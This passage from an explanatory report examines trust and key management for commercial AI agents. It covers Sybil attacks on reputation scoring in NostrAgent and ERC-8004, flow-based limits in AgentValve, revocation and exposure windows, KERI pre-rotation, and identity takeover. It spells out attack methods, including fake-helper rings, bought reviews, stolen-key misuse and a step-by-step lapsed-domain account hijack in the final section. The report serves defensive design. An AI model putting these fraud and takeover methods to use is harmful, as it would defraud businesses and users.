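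*s* = *d*ⁿ × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ

where *d* is a decay factor, normally 0.5, that makes long chains count for less. The software ignores chains of more than four steps or with a strength below 0.01. It combines the rest as follows:

trust = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

This is the probability that at least one of *k* chains is sound, if chain *i* is sound with probability *s*ᵢ and the chains are independent.

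Suppose Port Ellery's purchasing agent wants to pay in advance for a crane inspection. It trusts Marl, a broker's agent whose dishonest operator wants the money to go to Skerry, an inspection firm that doesn't exist. Marl creates *k* helpers and vouches for each, and every helper vouches for Skerry. All the confidences are 1. Each chain runs from the port to Marl to a helper to Skerry, so it has three steps and a strength of 0.5³ = 0.125. Skerry's score is 1 − 0.875ᵏ.

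| Helpers | Skerry's score | Score if the port's link to Marl counts only once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.487 | 0.381 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.498 |

Marl's score is only 0.5 because it is one step away. With six helpers, Skerry, the firm Marl invented, already scores 0.551, so the port trusts Skerry more than it trusts Marl.

The chains are not independent, because all of them pass through Marl. The last column corrects for this by counting the step to Marl only once. If each step has a 0.5 probability of being sound, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.75ᵏ), which rises as Marl creates more helpers but never exceeds 0.5.

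Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared steps always push the score up. They calculate that for two chains of two steps with one step in common, the excess is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. This bound is correct but covers only a pair of chains. With twenty helpers, the excess in the port's case is 0.433, about seven times as much. Larsen and Moghaddam leave measuring the bias in real networks to future work.

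Larsen and Moghaddam's own attacks also raised the scores of false agents. In one test, with three links from honest agents to false ones, the false agents scored 0.714 and the honest agents 1.0. In another, a ring of 20 false identities reached 0.998. *NostrAgent* relies on a price to discourage this. If each identity has to pay 1,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), the ring of 20 costs 20,000. But five identities reach 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, which is $5 if a bitcoin costs $100,000. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore call the scheme "Sybil-deterrent" and don't claim it is resistant.

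A higher price would deter more attackers but also cost honest operators more. If the port pays €5,000 for the inspection, a fraud that needs twenty identities stops being profitable once each identity costs €250. At that price, Tarn would owe €75,000 for its three hundred copies.

*NostrAgent* allows only favourable statements, so competitors can't ruin an agent's score with false complaints. But a port that has lost money to Skerry can't complain either, and can only withdraw any favourable statement it has made. Scoring also slows down as the network grows. In simulated networks where about one pair in seven was linked, scoring an agent took 3 milliseconds among 100 agents but 2.4 seconds among 500, which is already too slow for the port.

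### Reviews for sale on ERC-8004

Agents have been able to rate one another in public since 29 January 2026, when ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, the kind of public ledger where Keybase recorded its roots. Its identity registry gives each agent a number, held as a token the owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent. A reputation registry stores reviews. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it had not opened by mid-May.

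In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
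| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents left without reviews once the flagged ones are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. Even the small shares in the second row count agents whose files declare a service, whether or not it works.

The reputation registry's only rule against self-praise is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot review it. The owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new account and reviewing from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and between 98.7% and 100% of reviews on each chain included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 957 reviews labelled "miner-vouch", all of them favourable.

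One review is often enough to change an agent's standing. For the median agent on each chain, a single top mark raised the average above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts scores far outside that range. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

ERC-8004 is designed for verifiers to choose whose reviews to include rather than rely on a plain average. The specification warns that counting everyone's reviews invites Sybil attacks. Port Ellery would then have to decide which reviewers are real and independent, which is the problem it hoped the reviews would solve.

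To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's account back to its source and grouped reviewers who shared a source. They left out sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because these often serve many unrelated users.

This method can group unrelated accounts together and miss related ones. A currency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of customers from one ordinary account, which could make them look like one party. Some platforms also set up agents for other people. One account connected with a platform called Nookplot transferred 6,909 agent identities, each to a different address. If such a platform also sent its users their first few cents, the method would group them together. A careful attacker can avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. The percentages are therefore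 shares of suspicious reviewers, not of proven cheats.

The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from a common source wrote 21,863 reviews of only 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of the reviews gave a score of 70. On Base, someone funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave the top mark to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. Xiong and colleagues identified this group only by tracing the money through the contract, because their main method excludes contracts.

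But coordinated reviewers are not necessarily promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews typically lowered an agent's score by 9 points when the agent also had other reviews. Some of these reviewers may be automated rating services or rivals. Whatever their motives, the port could not count their reviews as separate opinions.

These attacks took place in a market with very little money. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. A fraud worth €20,000 would justify much more careful work than running 80 accounts that all follow the same script.

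### Sharing the capacity of one link

Marl's twenty helpers raised Skerry's score because each chain added to it, even though the port had chosen to trust only Marl. Flow-based trust prevents this by giving each link a limited capacity, which all the agents behind that link must share.

Raph Levien and Alex Aiken proposed applying the idea to public-key certificates in 1998. Levien then used it on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999, where members certified one another's standing. The site's software started from a few accounts that Levien trusted and sent a fixed number of units outwards along the certificates. Each account it accepted used up one unit, and accounts further from the start could pass on fewer. If a careless member certified a swindler with a thousand false accounts, the software would accept no more of them than that member had units to pass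 on.

The same limit holds in any network of this kind. If *C* is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones, no more than *C* can reach the dishonest agents, however many of them there are and however highly they rate one another. Researchers have since used this to limit unwanted messages, false votes and fraud in online marketplaces.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply it to payments between agents. They designed the system for open markets such as ERC-8004's, where more than 550,000 agents had registered by October. Each link's capacity is a sum of money, and a program on the blockchain allows a payment only if the links between payer and recipient can carry it.

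Suppose the port's purchasing agent has a link to Marl with a capacity of €5,000. Marl again creates its helpers and gives every link among them, and from them to Skerry, a capacity of €1 million. The port can still pay Skerry at most €5,000, however many helpers Marl creates. If it pays €3,000 now, the system reserves that much of the link to Marl, leaving €2,000 in total for Skerry, the helpers and anyone else Marl has invented.

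The port's verdict on the work settles the reservation.

| The port's verdict | Effect on the links the payment used | Effect on direct trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The €3,000 becomes available again | The port gains a direct link to Skerry worth €3,000 more |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | The €3,000 becomes available again | None |
| Bad | The €3,000 is gone for good | None |

A bad verdict thus also lowers the port's trust in Marl for making the recommendation. On NostrAgent, the port would have to lower that trust itself.

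Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount honest agents have at risk at any moment cannot exceed *C*. They also tested this by attaching up to 10,000 false identities to parts of a network built from Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk stayed at *C*, whereas rules based on the number of reviews or the volume of business allowed 10,000 times as much. Since the proof already guarantees this result, the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended. A common payment over a single link cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to process.

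The guarantee covers only one moment, and *C* can grow. If Skerry carries out ten real inspections at €5,000 each and the port is satisfied with them, the direct link grows to €50,000. Skerry can then take that amount and disappear. A swindler as patient as Jia Tan could build up trust this way, but only by doing real work for each honest victim, since business among the swindler's own agents adds nothing to *C*.

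Late discovery causes further losses. If the port hasn't noticed by the deadline that the inspection never took place, the system treats its silence as neutral and restores the capacity. Skerry can then cheat the port again for the same amount. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer deadline reduces this risk but ties up capacity for longer.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by paying honest firms and then complaining, which destroys capacity that other buyers need. Capping the length of chains limits this damage. With a maximum of six links, each euro that attackers have paid to honest agents can destroy at most €5 of capacity between honest agents. But a buyer can also tie up capacity for free by withholding its verdict until the deadline, and can do so repeatedly.

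Flow-based trust is hardest on honest strangers. Zhang and colleagues built an Ethereum network with 1,055 members and 1,628 links, then tried 100 payments between members who had some chain connecting them. In 44 cases, all the chains combined lacked the capacity for the payment, and even with the most generous limits on chains, only 50 payments went through. Nearly all went through in a larger artificial network with six links per member. An agent market might become that dense one day, but that doesn't help a haulier making its first booking now.

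*AgentValve* therefore lets a new seller buy its first link. Some members, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest, act as trust roots, and a seller that pays a non-refundable fee of €1,000 receives a link worth €1,000 from one of them. A thousand false sellers can't obtain more trust than they pay for, but an honest firm that wants customers to risk €20,000 on it has to give up €20,000. A refundable deposit would be much cheaper for that firm. The fee makes sense only for small first jobs, from which the firm can build trust through good work.

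*AgentValve* covers payers, so it would not apply directly to Tarn's booking, where the port risks an idle crew rather than a payment. The port could apply the same principle by setting a limit for each introducer. If it allows €20,000 of unsecured bookings on Brack Line's word, that total would stay the same whether Brack Line signs for one new haulier or fifty.

### Counting operators instead of agents

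In *AgentValve*, every agent is a separate member with its own links. If the port gave a €5,000 link to each of three hundred copies of one agent, it would risk €1.5 million on a single operator. That operator could also use the copies to supply three hundred reviews or references.

The obvious solution is to treat all of an operator's agents as one voter. The port's software would replace each agent with its operator and delete the duplicates before counting references. Three hundred references from Tarn's agents would become one, and Marl's twenty helpers would all be counted as Marl. A limit on credit would also apply to the operator as a whole. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend that ERC-8004 limit the influence of each principal instead of each address, and extend the ban on reviewing one's own agent to every account funded from the same source.

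But the port has to know who operates each agent before it can merge those with the same operator, and it was collecting references partly to find that out. Tarn will declare its three hundred copies, while Marl's operator will claim that its twenty helpers have twenty different owners. A rule that relies on declarations therefore reduces the influence of honest operators and leaves dishonest ones with all their votes. Software can guess at common ownership from payments, but it may merge unrelated customers who pay through the same exchange and miss an attacker who uses several bank accounts.

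The port can break the circle only with evidence from outside the web of trust. It could count only operators that a company register or an accredited issuer has identified. A swindler who wants twenty votes would then need twenty companies. If each company and its credentials cost €500, the total would be €10,000, far more than the cost of twenty key pairs. But a fraud worth €50,000 would still be profitable, and the port's software would have to check ownership records to detect that one person controls all twenty companies. Moltbook had the same weakness because it could count X accounts but not people, and X accounts cost much less than companies.

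The register and the issuer are also central authorities of the kind that Douceur thought necessary. The port could still decide whose references to believe, as Zimmermann wanted, but it would depend on someone else to tell it how many separate parties there are. Counting operators also wouldn't solve the problem of shared models. Brack Line, Quill Marine and Oster may be three separate companies whose agents all accept the same forged document because they run on the same model.

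The port also needs a rule for agents whose operators nobody has identified. It could give a single shared vote to all such agents that arrive through the same introducer. Marl would then gain no extra votes by inventing helpers, and operators would have a reason to prove who they are. But a self-employed haulier with one agent and no company credential would have to share a vote with every swindler the same introducer had let in.

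## Revoking and replacing keys

A reference for a key that was accurate in March may be unreliable by June, because a thief has copied the key or its owner has stopped using it. Revocation is a statement that others must no longer rely on a key. Tarn might revoke its booking agent's key for three reasons, each with different consequences for bookings already signed with it.

| Event | Bookings already signed | New bookings with the old key | Successor |
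|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | Doubtful if the thief could have signed them | Refuse at once | A new key, which the thief must not be able to choose |
| Tarn replaces the key on schedule | Still good | Accept for a short time while the news spreads | A new key, which the old one can introduce |
| Tarn withdraws the agent for bad conduct | Genuine | Refuse at once | None |

PGP's developers recognise the first two cases. Neal explains in *Key Superseded signature type*, a message to the standard's mailing list, that all of a key's signatures are suspect after a compromise, while old signatures remain valid if the owner merely replaced or retired the key. Draft wording in another message, *I-D Action*, calls revocations in these two cases "hard" and "soft", and counts a revocation as hard if the owner gives no reason. Neither kind suits an agent that has behaved badly, because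 a hard revocation would cast doubt on bookings that the agent really made, and a soft one would look like an ordinary retirement.

Operators also have more reasons to revoke an agent's key than a person's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a finished task, a change of model or instructions, corrupted memory and unusual patterns of calls, among others. It recommends four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension is useful when Tarn only suspects a problem, and retiring an agent instead of deleting it preserves the records an investigator would need.

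### Revocation in PGP and Keybase

A PGP user revokes a key by signing a revocation with that same key. The only other valid signer is a designated revocation key, but Gallagher and Gillmor (2026) note in *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* that the standard now discourages this feature. Someone who has lost the private key therefore cannot sign a revocation. GnuPG makes a revocation certificate when it creates a key, so that the owner can store the certificate elsewhere and use it if the key is lost. Tarn could keep a copy in a safe at its head office. A burglar who found the copy could revoke the key but could not sign bookings.

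As a second precaution, Tarn can set an expiry date, so that the key expires even if Tarn loses both it and the certificate. But PGP lets anyone who has the main key postpone that date by signing a new one, including a thief. Expiry therefore limits a thief only if Tarn keeps the main key offline and gives the agent a subkey, whose expiry date only the main key can change.

The port still has to learn of the revocation. Yamane, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver*, call revocation the weakest link in PGP, because no official channel exists for telling everyone that a key has been revoked. Owners usually posted revocations to the key servers, but Keybase points out that a dishonest server can drop updates that revoke a key or set an expiry date. It can still send the port updates that add keys or remove an expiry date, all with valid signatures.

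A Keybase server cannot selectively hide a revocation in this way, because it would also have to hide every later link in the user's chain. Clients keep a copy of each chain they have checked and raise an alarm if a later copy is shorter. A revocation can also withdraw an earlier statement, such as the proof for a Twitter account that Tarn no longer controls. Expiry offers little protection, since the sample link in Keybase's documentation is valid for 504,576,000 seconds, or sixteen years, so the port still has to check the chain regularly for new links.

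### The exposure window

A thief can use a stolen key at Port Ellery until the port's software stops accepting it. That time has three parts:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the time until Tarn detects the theft, *P* is the time to publish the revocation, and *R* is the time until the port next checks for revocations. If the thief makes *v* signed calls a second, the port may accept up to *v* × *W* of them.

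Suppose the thief makes 10 calls a second and the port refreshes its records hourly. If the revocation appears just after a refresh, the port can accept 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 calls before it refreshes again. If the revocation appears at a random moment, the average is 18,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, uses the same multiplication to argue that delays designed for people are too long for agents. A person making one request a second can make only 60 requests during a one-minute delay.

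Refreshing every minute would reduce the maximum from 36,000 calls to 600. But if Tarn takes six hours to notice the theft, the thief will already have made 216,000 calls, and a shorter refresh interval would not prevent any of them. Port Ellery could help by sending a receipt for every booking to an address at Tarn's head office that the agent cannot reach, so that Tarn would see any bookings it had not made.

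The port could also check the key's status before accepting each call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. But the port needs a rule for when the status server doesn't answer. If it accepts the booking anyway, a thief can block the server and keep using the key. If it refuses, a fault in the server stops honest bookings too. Alternatively, the server can notify ports when a key's status changes. South recommends the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services notify one another of security events almost immediately. This works for ports that already deal with Tarn and have subscribed. A port receiving its first booking from Tarn has no old copy of the key and has to fetch the current record anyway.

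Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation where an agent made 100 calls per time step and a revocation took five steps to spread.

| Method | Calls accepted after revocation |
|---|---|
| Notify everyone immediately | 500 |
| Check the credential's status during use | 2,400 |
| Let the credential expire after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Let the credential expire after 50 calls | 50 |

These figures follow from the formulas in the simulation, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it on a working system. South recommends the call limit because a thief gains nothing by working faster. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so a thief who steals the credentials of all three hundred copies of Tarn's agent gets 15,000 calls. The ports would also need a shared count, because forty ports counting separately would accept 2,000 calls on one credential. Even with a shared count,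 a thief could reserve a crane for forty containers with one call.

### Credentials that last minutes

If an agent's credential expires after five minutes, Tarn can cut the agent off by not renewing the credential. A server at Tarn signs a certificate for the agent's key, and the agent requests another before the current one expires. The port only has to check the expiry time. At 10 calls a second, someone who steals the key can make at most 3,000 calls after the last renewal.

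Five-minute certificates make the fleet dependent on the server. Three hundred copies would need 86,400 certificates a day, and an outage of more than five minutes would stop them all. Clocks would also have to agree closely. The software that Larsen and Moghaddam built for NostrAgent tolerates a difference of 60 seconds, which is a fifth of a certificate's life.

Whoever runs the server can also shut down any agent, and an intruder on the server can issue certificates to their own agents. The server's key has to be online because it signs a certificate every second, and the port still needs a way to learn if someone has stolen the key. Short lifetimes therefore move part of the revocation problem to the issuer. They work best against someone who has copied a credential and left, and less well against an intruder who is still inside the agent's computer and can request renewals as the agent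 does.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, did not enforce expiry on the tokens agents use to show their permissions. Some tokens stayed valid for hours, long enough for a thief to repeat a hotel reservation many times.

Website certificates show why engineers have come to prefer expiry. Certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for these certificates by voting in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which reduces the maximum certificate lifetime in stages, passed with no votes against and five certificate authorities abstaining.

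| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, plans to lower its own limit to 99 days on 1 March 2027, two weeks before the deadline.

According to the ballot, browsers cannot depend on revocation checks. A single web page may require dozens, and browsers often give up when the answers are slow. Authorities must revoke some certificates within 24 hours but don't consistently do so. Expiry is "incredibly reliable" because the browser needs only the certificate and a clock. A certificate also records facts that were true on the day of issue, so the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or someone else has obtained the key.

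This is good evidence that expiry works better than revocation checks across a large open network. It is weaker evidence for five-minute credentials, since even the 2029 limit is 47 days, long enough for a thief making 10 calls a second to make over 40 million. The Forum also has a separate class of short-lived certificates, which could initially last up to ten days and later only seven. Tarn's server would have to renew credentials far more often than the web's authorities renew certificates.

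### Choosing the next key in advance

After a key is stolen, Tarn has to introduce a new one, but the thief can try to do the same. If the old key is enough to authorize a new one, as any device key is on Keybase, the thief may do so first.

Pre-rotation prevents this. Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, made it the basis of a system for managing keys without a central authority. For Tarn's agent it would work like this:

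1. Tarn generates two key pairs, *K*₀ and *K*₁. It puts *K*₀ on the agent's server and locks *K*₁ away at head office.
2. It publishes a first statement containing the public key of *K*₀ and the hash of the public key of *K*₁. The hash commits Tarn to *K*₁ without revealing it.
3. The agent signs its bookings with *K*₀.
4. When Tarn wants to replace *K*₀, it generates *K*₂ and publishes a second statement. This contains the public key of *K*₁ and the hash of *K*₂'s public key, and Tarn signs it with *K*₁.
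5. The port's software hashes the public key of *K*₁ and compares the result with the hash in the first statement. If they match and the signature is valid, it accepts *K*₁ and stops accepting *K*₀.

In general, the port accepts *K*ₙ as the next key only if

H(*K*ₙ) = the hash published with *K*ₙ₋₁

where H is the hash function. A thief who has *K*₀ can sign false bookings until Tarn replaces it, but cannot appoint a successor, because no key of the thief's will match the published hash. Tarn can also replace *K*₀ after losing it, because only *K*₁ has to sign. The name attached to the keys doesn't change, since KERI derives it from the first statement.

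The protection depends on where Tarn keeps *K*₁. If both keys are on the agent's server, an intruder can steal them, set a new key and lock Tarn out permanently. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) notes that such a capture may be irreversible, because no administrator can restore the account. If Tarn loses *K*₁, it can never replace *K*₀ under the same name. A company can reduce both risks by dividing authority among several next keys, for example by requiring any two of three directors to sign.

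### KERI's witnesses

Pre-rotation does not stop Tarn, or someone who has its keys, from showing different histories to different ports. KERI defends against this with a group of witnesses, which Tarn names in its published statements. Each witness signs a receipt for the first valid version of a statement it sees and normally refuses any other. A port accepts the statement only when enough witnesses have signed.

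Suppose Tarn names *N* witnesses and a statement needs receipts from *M* of them. Two conflicting versions would need 2*M* receipts in total, so at least 2*M* − *N* witnesses would have to sign both. If no more than *F* witnesses are dishonest, conflicting versions cannot both succeed as long as

2*M* − *N* > *F*

With four witnesses and a threshold of three, at least two would have to sign both versions, so one dishonest witness is not enough. The system also keeps working if one of the four is offline.

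But Tarn chooses the witnesses, and could pick firms with the same owner. Trust over IP therefore says verifiers should have their own watchers, which keep the first version of a record they see and compare later versions with it. Two conflicting versions signed by the same key prove misconduct, and the specification advises verifiers to stop trusting the name unless its owner can repair the record. This threat is serious for a company with a valuable name, but weaker for a small haulier whose record few watchers have copied, or for a swindler who planned to abandon the name anyway.

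Watchers also protect against the misuse of stolen old keys. If someone obtains *K*₀ years later and uses it to write a false continuation from the first statement, any port that has already seen the move to *K*₁ will reject it. Port Ellery has not seen Tarn's history from before the first booking, so it would need to rely on a watcher that has.

### NostrAgent's hour of grace

NostrAgent uses pre-rotation without witnesses. Larsen and Moghaddam measured how quickly revocations and key replacements reach Nostr's servers, called relays. In 90 runs, a delegation's revocation became visible on all three test relays in a median of 337 milliseconds, and replacing a key took 236 milliseconds. The relays ran in a local test setup, so these times exclude internet delays. Larsen and Moghaddam also tried five public relays, but two were unreachable.

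The NostrAgent paper measures only one part of the exposure window, *P*, the time to publish. After a key replacement, NostrAgent allows a grace period, normally 3,600 seconds, before verifiers reject the old key. This gives relays time to distribute the replacement, but a stolen key continues to work for the whole hour. At 10 calls a second, a thief could again make 36,000 calls. The grace period is also more than ten thousand times as long as the median publication time. An hour's overlap is sensible for a routine replacement, but after a theft it should be close to zero, so the statement that replaces a key should give the reason.

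Nostr relays do not compare their records. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that NostrAgent cannot detect someone sending conflicting histories to separate groups of relays. They advise verifiers to query many relays, which helps if at least one of them has the true history. A port whose relays have all missed the replacement could keep accepting the old key long after the hour ends.

### Permissions given under the old key

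Before the theft, Tarn's agent may have used *K*₀ to delegate part of its authority, for instance by letting another agent handle customs forms. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, replacing a stolen key invalidated such delegations, and the agent had to issue them again with the new key. This contradicts their description of the design, in which an operator can replace a stolen key without losing delegations.

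The customs agent has to stop until its reissued permission arrives. After a theft, though, reissuing excludes any permissions the thief granted with *K*₀, because Tarn will renew only those it recognises.

Under KERI, a permission normally remains valid when Tarn changes its key. Tarn records a hash of the permission in its published history, and KERI calls this record a seal. This suits routine key changes. But if a thief has added seals, Tarn can use its next key to publish a key change that branches off before them, and ports will treat the thief's branch as disputed. Tarn can do this only for entries made since its last key change, so it must notice the theft before its next routine one.

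### Proving when someone signed

Suppose a thief copies Tarn's key on Tuesday and Tarn revokes it on Wednesday. On Friday, the thief signs a booking and dates it Monday. The signature is valid and the date is earlier than the theft, so a port that relies on the date will conclude that Tarn made the booking. Tarn could also falsely claim a theft. If it regretted an expensive booking it made on Monday, it could say that someone had stolen its key on Sunday. Under PGP's rule for hard revocations, the real booking would become suspect, along with everything else the key had signed.

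The port can protect itself by having an independent service timestamp each signed booking when it arrives. The port sends the service a hash of the signed booking, and the service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time, which proves that the booking's signature existed by then. The thief's Friday booking cannot get a Monday timestamp unless the service is dishonest or someone has stolen its key too.

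| Proven time of the signature | What the port can conclude |
|---|---|
| Before the theft | Tarn's agent signed |
| After the theft but before Tarn published the revocation | The agent or the thief signed, and the port could not have known about the theft |
| After publication | The port should have refused, if it had the latest record |
| Unknown | The port cannot tell whether the signature came before the theft |

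A shared log can prove when a revocation was published, but often only Tarn has evidence of when the key was stolen. The safest rule for the port is therefore to count every booking timestamped before the revocation was published, whatever Tarn says about when the theft happened. This gives Tarn a reason to detect thefts and publish revocations quickly. Trust over IP similarly holds that whoever controls a key remains responsible for its compromise even after repairing the record.

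A log can also supply the date. Each Keybase link contains a directory root, which shows that the user signed the link after that root appeared. The first later root that covers the link shows that the link existed by then. But this dates only statements in the chain, so it doesn't date the bookings that Tarn's agent sends straight to the port. With KERI, Tarn could record the hash of each booking in its history to prove whether the booking came before or after a change of key. At 10 bookings a second, that history would become very long, so Tarn could instead combine each minute's 600 bookings in a Merkle tree and record only the root.

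### Who else should be able to revoke

Tarn has good reason to revoke a stolen key, but less reason to withdraw an agent that makes money by reserving cranes it doesn't need. An operator that set out to cheat will never withdraw its agent, so someone else must be able to withdraw it.

PGP doesn't let outsiders revoke a key, but anyone who has vouched for it can withdraw their signature. Gillmor and Gallagher (2025), in *Revocation in OpenPGP*, describe how a company's IT department could do this for an employee's key. If Tarn's key depends on three marginally trusted introducers and Quill Marine withdraws its signature, *m* falls from three to two, and GnuPG at the port no longer treats the key as valid. The port must first learn of the withdrawal, though, and a port with a fully trusted introducer would still accept the key. Gillmor and Gallagher also proposed a better way for owners to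 delegate the power to revoke, but their draft expired in September 2025.

Certificate authorities have more power, since a revocation by the issuer applies to everyone who checks. An insurer or freight association that issued Tarn's credentials could have the same power. It would probably hear complaints from several ports before any one port saw a pattern. But a mistaken or malicious revocation could stop three hundred copies of an honest company's agent, and a rival would have a motive to file false complaints.

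More parties could therefore have the power to suspend an agent than to revoke its key. The association might let any of a few named parties suspend an agent for 24 hours, and require a second party to confirm before the suspension becomes permanent. A suspended agent should still be able to cancel bookings. Otherwise Port Ellery might keep a crane waiting for forty containers that aren't coming, because its software rejected the cancellation.

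Tarn's head office needs similar control over its own agents. KERI lets one identity create another and keep a veto over its keys. A thief who stole the booking agent's current and next keys could not replace them without head office's approval. Even if head office approved one false replacement, it could still help the agent recover if it noticed the theft before approving a second.

Revoking a key does not stop an operator from running the same software under a new key. If Tarn withdraws an agent for bad conduct, or the association does so against Tarn's wishes, the revocation notice should identify the company and the software version as well as the key. Ports could then recognise the agent when it returned, provided they required evidence of the operator's identity with each new key.

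## When an identity changes hands or is abandoned

An operator with a bad record can return under a new key. Sometimes someone else takes over an agent and keeps the same key. Tarn Freight's control of its agent's identity can change or end in several ways, and each leaves some of the evidence that Port Ellery checks unchanged.

| Event | What still passes the port's checks | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
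| The employee who held the key leaves | Signatures made with the key | Tarn may have lost control of the key, or the former employee may still have a copy |
| An investor buys Tarn's shares | The key and Tarn's company credentials | Other people run Tarn, but Tarn still answers for its agent |
| Tarn sells the booking business | The key and the agent's record | Another company should answer for new bookings |
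| Tarn dissolves | The key, and any credential that hasn't expired | Nobody is left to answer |
| Tarn's domain lapses | Keys that ports fetched earlier | Whoever registers the domain next can publish new keys there |
| A platform gives Tarn's handle to someone else | Tarn's old signed statement, but not the post | A stranger can post new proofs under the old handle |
| A platform closes the interface that proofs use | Signatures made with the key | Ports can no longer check the account, as happened to some Keybase proofs |

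A credential that names Tarn is still correct after a share sale, because Tarn remains the same legal entity with the same registration number and debts. If Tarn sells only the booking business, the credential names the wrong company. Tarn may cease to exist in a merger, but the surviving company normally takes over its debts by law.

### Dead addresses in PGP's web

PGP's web of trust shows how abandoned identities pile up when nobody has to renew them. Leiding and Dähn (2016), in *Dead Letters to Alice*, copied a key server's database as it stood in October 2014 and tested its 3,183,950 distinct, correctly formatted email addresses between February and July 2015. They checked that each address's domain existed and had a mail server, then asked each server whether it would accept mail for a long random mailbox name that almost certainly didn't exist. If a server said yes, its answers couldn't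 show which mailboxes existed, so they set its addresses aside. They asked the other servers about each address from the database, disconnecting before they sent any message.

| Result | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| The mailbox exists | 34.6% |
| The mailbox does not exist | 28.0% |
| The domain is missing or cannot receive mail | 12.9% |
| The server does not reveal which mailboxes exist | 17.9% |
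| Technical error | 6.5% |

At least 41% of the email addresses were dead. When Leiding and Dähn repeated the test on a random 1% of the addresses in August, 87.7% gave the same result. PGP never checks an address when a user creates a key, so some of the dead addresses had probably never worked. A mailbox that still exists may go unread or now belong to someone else.

Leiding and Dähn suggest that software treat a key as revoked if its email address no longer works. This is sensible for new bookings, since a company that can't receive email is hard to bill. It would be too strict for old ones, because a mailbox that closed in June is no reason to doubt a booking made in March. Port Ellery could send a test message to Tarn's address before accepting a first booking. If the message bounced, the port would have a reason to ask questions. A reply would prove little, though, because a stranger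 who had registered Tarn's lapsed domain could also reply.

### Debian's clear-out

Debian's developers use their PGP keys to upload software that millions of computers install, so an abandoned key there is more dangerous than an abandoned email address. In 2009, nearly 90% of the project's keys had only 1,024 bits, and computers were becoming fast enough to break them. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* (Wolf and González Quiroga, 2018) describes how Debian phased them out. After years of discussion, the project announced in July 2014 that it would remove all keys shorter than 2,048 bits the following January. The removal left 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, unable to participate fully. Two and a half years later, no one had yet acted on 167 of the removed keys.

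Wolf and González Quiroga think most of the owners had become inactive long before. There is some evidence for this in what happened when Debian later introduced an easy way for developers to confirm that they had left: 16 of the 20 who did so in the first month had the old short keys. Before the clear-out, many keys that could be used to publish software probably belonged to people who no longer paid attention to the project. A thief who copied one could have used it with little risk that the owner would notice.

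The signatures gave little warning. Debian's members usually sign one another's keys without an expiry date, so two people who met to sign keys in 2003 have no reason to do it again. The most active developers were among the first to replace their keys and collect new signatures. Drawings of the web from the following years show a cluster of new keys weakly linked to a cluster of old ones. Wolf and González Quiroga judged this split by eye, but colouring the signatures by age made it visible even earlier. The port would likewise learn more from the date of the latest signature on Tarn's key than from the number of them.

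Wolf and González Quiroga also estimated how long people stay, using 124 versions of the keyring from July 2008 to July 2016. About half of the participants remained at the end, and the clear-out caused a sharp drop. Each signature a person had received was associated with a 0.83% lower risk of leaving. However, the study partly defined leaving as no longer receiving signatures, so some of this link comes from the method.

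### Takeovers through lapsed names

The best evidence of deliberate takeovers comes from package registries, the public stores from which programmers and their tools download software. In January 2026, popey (2026), in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains*, described a series of attacks on the Snap Store, which distributes programs for Linux. They work like this:

1. The attacker looks for a publisher whose account uses an email address at a lapsed domain.
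2. The attacker registers the domain and can then receive the publisher's email.
3. The attacker asks the store to reset the account's password, and the store sends the link to that address.
4. The attacker logs in and releases a new version of the publisher's program, which users receive as an ordinary update.

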